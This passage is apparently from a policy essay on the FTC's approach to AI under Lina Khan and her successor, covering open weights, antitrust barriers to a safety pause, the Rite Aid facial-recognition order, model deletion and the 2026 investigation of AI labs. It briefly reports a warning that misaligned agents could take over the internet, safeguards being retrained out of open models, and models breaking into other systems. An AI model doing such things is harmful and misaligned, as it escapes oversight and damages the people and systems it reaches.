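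Khan gave three caveats about open models. A developer may start out open to attract users and then close once those users depend on it, as the FTC accused Facebook of doing with outside apps. A licence can forbid the uses that would threaten the developer. And criminals can use open models, for example to clone voices for fraud or to make sexual images of people without their consent.

The strongest support for open weights soon came from China. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best on mathematics and coding tests, and other Chinese developers followed with strong open models. These gave start-ups an alternative to closed American models, much as Khan had hoped. But DeepSeek also weakened her claim that control of inputs would keep challengers out, because it had reached this level with much less computing power than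 the American leaders. Meta, the main American champion of open weights, began to reconsider its approach. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to release.

Khan's caveat about criminals is the hardest to deal with. A company that offers its model only through its own servers can block a user, add a safeguard or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot recall them, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. That risk may be acceptable for a model that writes mediocre phishing emails, but it is much harder to accept for one that can break into computer networks on its own. Khan said that policymakers should be "clear-eyed about the risks" but did not say at what level of capability, if any, a developer should keep its weights closed.

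### Could rivals agree to slow down?

Competition can also push developers to take risks with safety. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that by July 2026 each leading developer might prefer that everyone slow down, but none wanted to do it alone. That September, Khan argued from the *Keppel* case that the FTC could treat reckless racing as an unfair method of competition. Many developers instead wanted an agreement among themselves.

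Such an agreement could be illegal. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits against their harms. But courts condemn agreements to limit output "per se", meaning without hearing any justification, and a pause is in form an agreement to stop developing and releasing products. The legal risk grows with the commitment. A company that pauses on its own faces little risk, and separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend than a formal pact. The notices, inspections and penalties that would make a pact work would also be good evidence of its existence.

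Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but that few companies would risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out.

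In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower AI development. He argued that AI was speeding up its own development, and that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet. His plan included common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which he said would need government support because some forms of coordination were "legally challenging". He wanted a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competitors hold safety discussions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). Senators had earlier secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill while it was under negotiation, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

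Ferguson, by then chair of the FTC, opposed an antitrust exemption for AI companies, though he stressed that this was his personal opinion. Godoy's *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026) quotes him as saying that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption are seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", an argument Khan could also have made. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives were driving a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept companies in their current positions would therefore suit Anthropic very well.

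Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, made an anti-monopoly case against an exemption in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She argued that companies can share safety information without colluding, and that the threat of lawsuits already discourages investors from funding dangerous products. She warned that a cartel could escape that pressure. She is right about sharing information, but this addresses only part of Amodei's request, because telling a rival about a danger is different from both companies agreeing to stop. Liability may also come too late if the first serious accident is a catastrophe.

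By September 21, plaintiffs had already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, and many of them instead wanted the FTC and the Justice Department to issue guidance on what they would allow. Federal guidance is the most popular compromise, but the lawsuit exposes a weakness in it, because it cannot stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing.

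Khan was partly responsible for the lack of guidance. In December 2024, her FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into new ones.

Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution. If Congress required developers to stop when a model reached a defined level of danger, obeying the law would not be a conspiracy. A statute would also avoid the self-policing that Khan opposes. In late September 2026, AI executives signed a voluntary "constitution" at the White House, which Trump described as "morally" binding. ABC News reported that Khan dismissed it days later, comparing it to social media companies' proposal a decade earlier to police themselves.

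## How was enforcement meant to change the industry, and what came of it?

Khan's FTC could sue only a few AI companies a year, so its cases had to influence companies it never sued. At the agency's Tech Summit on AI in January 2024, Khan gave four principles for doing this. The FTC would watch for bottlenecks in the AI stack, examine the incentives that business models create, hold responsible whoever has the capability and control to prevent a harm, and write remedies with clear prohibitions.

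### Four ways to change a company's behaviour

The FTC focused on bottlenecks because companies that own chips or clouds might charge "extractive fees" or impose coercive terms on developers. Its study of AI partnerships was one way to apply pressure, since a company that knows the agency is reading its contracts has a reason to leave out terms it would not want to defend. The FTC could also sue, as it did to block Nvidia's bid for Arm. In *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan*, Khan (2024) told an audience of start-ups that both companies had thrived since the deal collapsed. Their share prices show that blocking the deal did not ruin either company, but they do not show what a merged company would have done to its rivals.

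Khan's interest in business models came from online advertising. A company that sells targeted ads earns more the more it knows about people, and Khan thought model training would give companies another reason to collect data. For example, an accounting-software company that had promised to use its customers' records only to run the service could get a lot of training data by quietly rewriting that promise. Khan said companies should have to actively notify customers of such a change, and the FTC warned that a deceptive one may be illegal. Start-ups had also told Khan they were afraid that using a developer's model would give the developer their commercial secrets. In both cases the FTC meant to use the law on deception to hold companies to their promises.

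Robocalls illustrate the principle on liability. An illegal calling campaign usually needs several businesses. A lead generator might run a website offering insurance quotes, collect visitors' phone numbers and claim that they agreed to receive calls. A telemarketer buys the list, and an internet phone company carries huge numbers of calls cheaply. If the FTC sues only the telemarketer, the owner can start again under another name with the same list and phone service. So in a 2023 sweep, the agency also pursued lead generators and internet phone companies. A phone company that could be liable has a reason to check its customers, and turning one away can stop millions of calls.

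In AI, the equivalent of the phone company might be a firm that sells voice cloning to fraudsters. But the robocall cases had a firmer legal basis than most AI cases would. A federal telemarketing rule forbids anyone from substantially helping a telemarketer if they know, or deliberately avoid knowing, that it is breaking the law. Khan's other example, companies that process payments for scammers, also concerned firms "knowingly facilitating fraud". Her precedents therefore supported holding suppliers liable when they know what their customers are doing. In the Rytr case, the FTC tried to go further by holding a supplier liable without alleging such knowledge, but it later gave up the theory.

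Khan wanted remedies with bright-line rules because they are easier to enforce. A company can argue for years about whether its use of data was reasonable, but it has less room to dispute whether it sold people's location data. FTC orders against the data brokers X-Mode and InMarket restricted their use and sale of sensitive location data, and Khan said that sensitive health, location and browsing data were "simply off the table" for training models. This was a fair description of those orders, but the FTC had made no general rule against training models on such data.

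### Rite Aid's facial recognition

The FTC's December 2023 settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, included both a clear prohibition and an order to delete algorithms. According to the FTC, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. Two contractors helped it build a database of tens of thousands of images, many of poor quality, from sources such as security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. The FTC (2023) alleged in its complaint that the software alerted employees by email or phone app when it matched a customer's face to the database, and that employees then followed customers, searched them, ordered them out or called the police.

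Thousands of the matches were wrong. In one five-day period, the system produced more than 900 alerts for a single person in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle, CBS News reported. An employee also stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before using it, had not tracked its errors, and had not told customers about it. False matches were more likely in stores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group.

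These allegations fit the three-part unfairness test well. Being searched or publicly accused of theft is a serious injury, and customers could not avoid a system they didn't know about. Software that places one person in 130 stores in a week also does little to prevent shoplifting. But Rite Aid told reporters that it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations, according to Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition*. It said it had piloted the system in a limited number of stores and stopped more than three years earlier, before the FTC began investigating. The company settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

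The settlement required Rite Aid to:

- stop using facial recognition for surveillance for five years;
- destroy the system's photos and videos of customers within 45 days, a deadline reported by HIPAA Journal, a trade publication;
- delete any data, models or algorithms derived from those images, as the legal blog Inside Privacy explained;
- identify within 60 days the outside companies that had received the images, and tell them to delete the images and anything built from them;
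- put safeguards on any other automated biometric surveillance, and drop it if the risks could not be controlled.

The chief executive also had to certify every year that Rite Aid was complying. The FTC announced no fine, even though it had accused Rite Aid of violating a 2010 data security order, and such violations can lead to penalties. The company was in bankruptcy at the time. It closed its last stores in October 2025, with more than three years of the ban left.

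### Deleting the model

Model deletion closes a gap in ordinary privacy remedies. Suppose a company unlawfully collects a million photos of faces and trains a recognition model on them. If the FTC makes it delete only the photos, the company loses little, because it can keep selling the model. If it has to delete the model too, it loses what it gained from breaking the law, and other companies have less reason to try the same thing. The remedy also takes something valuable from a first offender, even though the *AMG* ruling had restricted refunds. The FTC had already announced a similar settlement with Everalbum, a photo app, in January 2021, five months before Khan arrived.

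Enforcing a deletion order is difficult. A model's weights are files that an employee can copy onto a drive, and the FTC cannot search every drive. It relies largely on company certifications, outside assessors and people willing to report a violation. Copies held by other companies are even harder to control. Rite Aid had to tell its suppliers to delete what they had received, but the suppliers had not signed the settlement, so the FTC had much less power over any that ignored the request.

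Model deletion is also a much less credible threat against a large general-purpose model than against a small model trained mostly on unlawful data, such as the face recogniser in the earlier example. If 1% of the text used to train a billion-dollar model came from unlawfully collected emails, engineers would have no reliable way to remove everything the model learned from them except to retrain it without them. A judge might refuse to order the destruction of the whole model over such a small share of its data, and the developer's lawyers would know that. Khan's FTC never used model deletion against a leading chatbot.

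### Small targets and the OpenAI investigation

Most of the companies in the FTC's AI cases, such as DoNotPay and Rytr, were small. The FTC also pursued larger ones, including Rite Aid and Amazon's Ring, which it accused in 2023 of letting employees spy on customers through their home cameras. But no case under Khan produced an order over how a leading developer had built or released a chatbot. Since consent orders bind only the companies that sign them, OpenAI and Google had no legal duty to follow the terms that Rytr or Rite Aid had accepted.

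The FTC came closest with OpenAI, which it began investigating in July 2023 over possible violations of consumer-protection law (Hamilton, 2023, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC*). Details became known because *The Washington Post* published what appeared to be part of the civil investigative demand, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The law firm Mintz (2023) wrote that the FTC was examining whether OpenAI's privacy or data-security practices were unfair or deceptive, and whether the company had broken the law in connection with risks of harm to consumers, including harm to their reputations. ChatGPT could harm a person's reputation if, for example, it invented a criminal record for them and an employer believed it.

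When Khan left eighteen months later, the FTC had not announced a complaint or settlement, so the investigation gave other developers no public decision to learn from. The FTC may have found no violation, run out of time, or persuaded OpenAI to change something privately.

### Did the warnings change anything?

Counting orders may understate what the FTC achieved. An investigation costs a company money and takes up executives' time even if no order follows. Bloomberg Law's *FTC’s Rite Aid Action Puts AI Facial Recognition Users on Notice* (2023) described the settlement as a warning to companies using AI, and quoted a statement that the order was a "baseline" for a fairness programme. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend used the case to advise companies on working with their facial-recognition vendors. Opponents of the strategy also thought it affected behaviour. The software industry complained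 that the Rytr order would have a "chilling effect", a prediction that companies would react to an order that did not bind them.

This shows that lawyers were paying attention, but there is less evidence that their clients acted differently. Rytr dropped its review feature before the FTC published its complaint, though a company under investigation has an obvious reason to do that. Microsoft gave up its non-voting seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership. Deterrence may explain that decision, but Microsoft said it no longer needed the seat because OpenAI's new board had made progress. A better test of the Rite Aid settlement's wider influence would be to compare how many retailers checked the accuracy of their facial recognition before and after it, which legal memos don't show.

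Deterrence also depends on what companies expect the agency to do next. A developer planning a product for the next five years has less reason to follow a warning that it expects the next FTC chair to withdraw.

### Undoing the orders and removing the posts

In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan ordered a review that covered investigations begun under the previous administration and more than a dozen orders, consent decrees and injunctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC's AI Enforcement Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve* (2025). The Rytr order was the first the FTC set aside. Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026) noted that the agency rarely sets aside an order unless the company has petitioned. Only two of the five commissioners' seats were filled at the time, according to Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* (2025).

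The FTC also removed at least three posts about AI from its website. Citing *Wired*, Bellan (2025), in *FTC removes Lina Khan-era posts about AI risks and open source*, listed posts on open-weight models, consumers' concerns about AI, and the risk of harm to consumers, the last of them published only weeks before Khan left. Removing the post on open-weight models is odd, because the AI Action Plan also encouraged them. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that under Biden the FTC had put warning labels on older guidance it disagreed with and left it online. It also quoted an unnamed FTC source who told *Wired* that the removals raised concerns under federal records law. Blog posts were never binding, but Khan's FTC had used them to put companies on notice, and her successors could withdraw them without making a rule or going to court.

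Cases against false advertising continued after the change. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes several, including one over a service called "Active Listening". Its sellers claimed to target ads using conversations picked up by people's smart devices. The FTC alleged that the service did not listen to anyone and consisted of email lists bought from data brokers and resold at a markup. A media company agreed to pay $880,000, and two smaller firms agreed to pay $25,000 each. The FTC also settled with FBA Machine, a business-opportunity seller that it had sued under Khan. The settlement included a $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended because the defendants could not pay.

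Like Khan's FTC, Ferguson's is applying a 1914 law to AI, and it has also proposed a new use of that law's ban on deception. Under a draft policy statement of July 1, 2026, a developer could be acting deceptively if it steered a model away from accurate answers for undisclosed purposes. Ordinary mistakes would not count. But it might be deceptive for a chatbot to recommend its owner's hotels when a user asked for the best ones, unless the company had disclosed this clearly and not just in fine print.

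### The president's control of the FTC

The policy change was partly an ordinary result of an election, but the president also gained much more power over the agency. In March 2025, Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner who had served with Khan. The stated reason was that her service was "inconsistent with" the administration's priorities, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The FTC Act did not allow removal for that reason, so Slaughter sued, and a lower court ruled in her favour.

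The Supreme Court ruled for Trump by 6 to 3 on June 29, 2026. The Court held that the Act's limits on removal violate the separation of powers, as Venable's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners* (2026) explains. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, its 1935 decision that Franklin Roosevelt had acted unlawfully in removing another FTC commissioner. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "the President may remove his subordinates at will", according to ABC News' *In major blow to independent agencies, Supreme Court upholds Trump firing* (2026). Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, accused the majority of endorsing "total executive control".

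A president who dislikes an FTC investigation can now fire the commissioners who support it. That makes the agency's long-term warnings less believable, whichever party is in power. It could also help a future president who shares Khan's views, since commissioners from a previous administration could no longer resist a change of policy.

### The investigation of 2026

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). AI executives had signed their voluntary accord at the White House the day before the confirmation, as Ruberry's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026) noted. The investigation also covers METR,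 which tests models for dangerous capabilities, according to Capelouto and Gold's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026).

The FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14. Each was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. The agency also planned to make top executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations later. The request for marketing material suggests one possible case. If a company advertised its models as safe while its own records showed them breaking into other systems, the FTC could allege deception without deciding how safe a model must be.

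Ten days before the demands went out, Khan dismissed the investigation on television, saying Ferguson had stated plainly that Trump alone decides what the FTC does, ABC News reported. *Trump v. Slaughter* gives her argument legal force, and Ferguson also co-chairs the president's new AI task force. But the FTC opened the investigation before the accord, and it demanded the kind of evidence about what executives knew that Khan had called for. Her own investigation of OpenAI had also begun with a long list of questions and led to no public case. By early December 2026, the FTC had announced no charges against either company.

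State governments can act without the president's approval. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.
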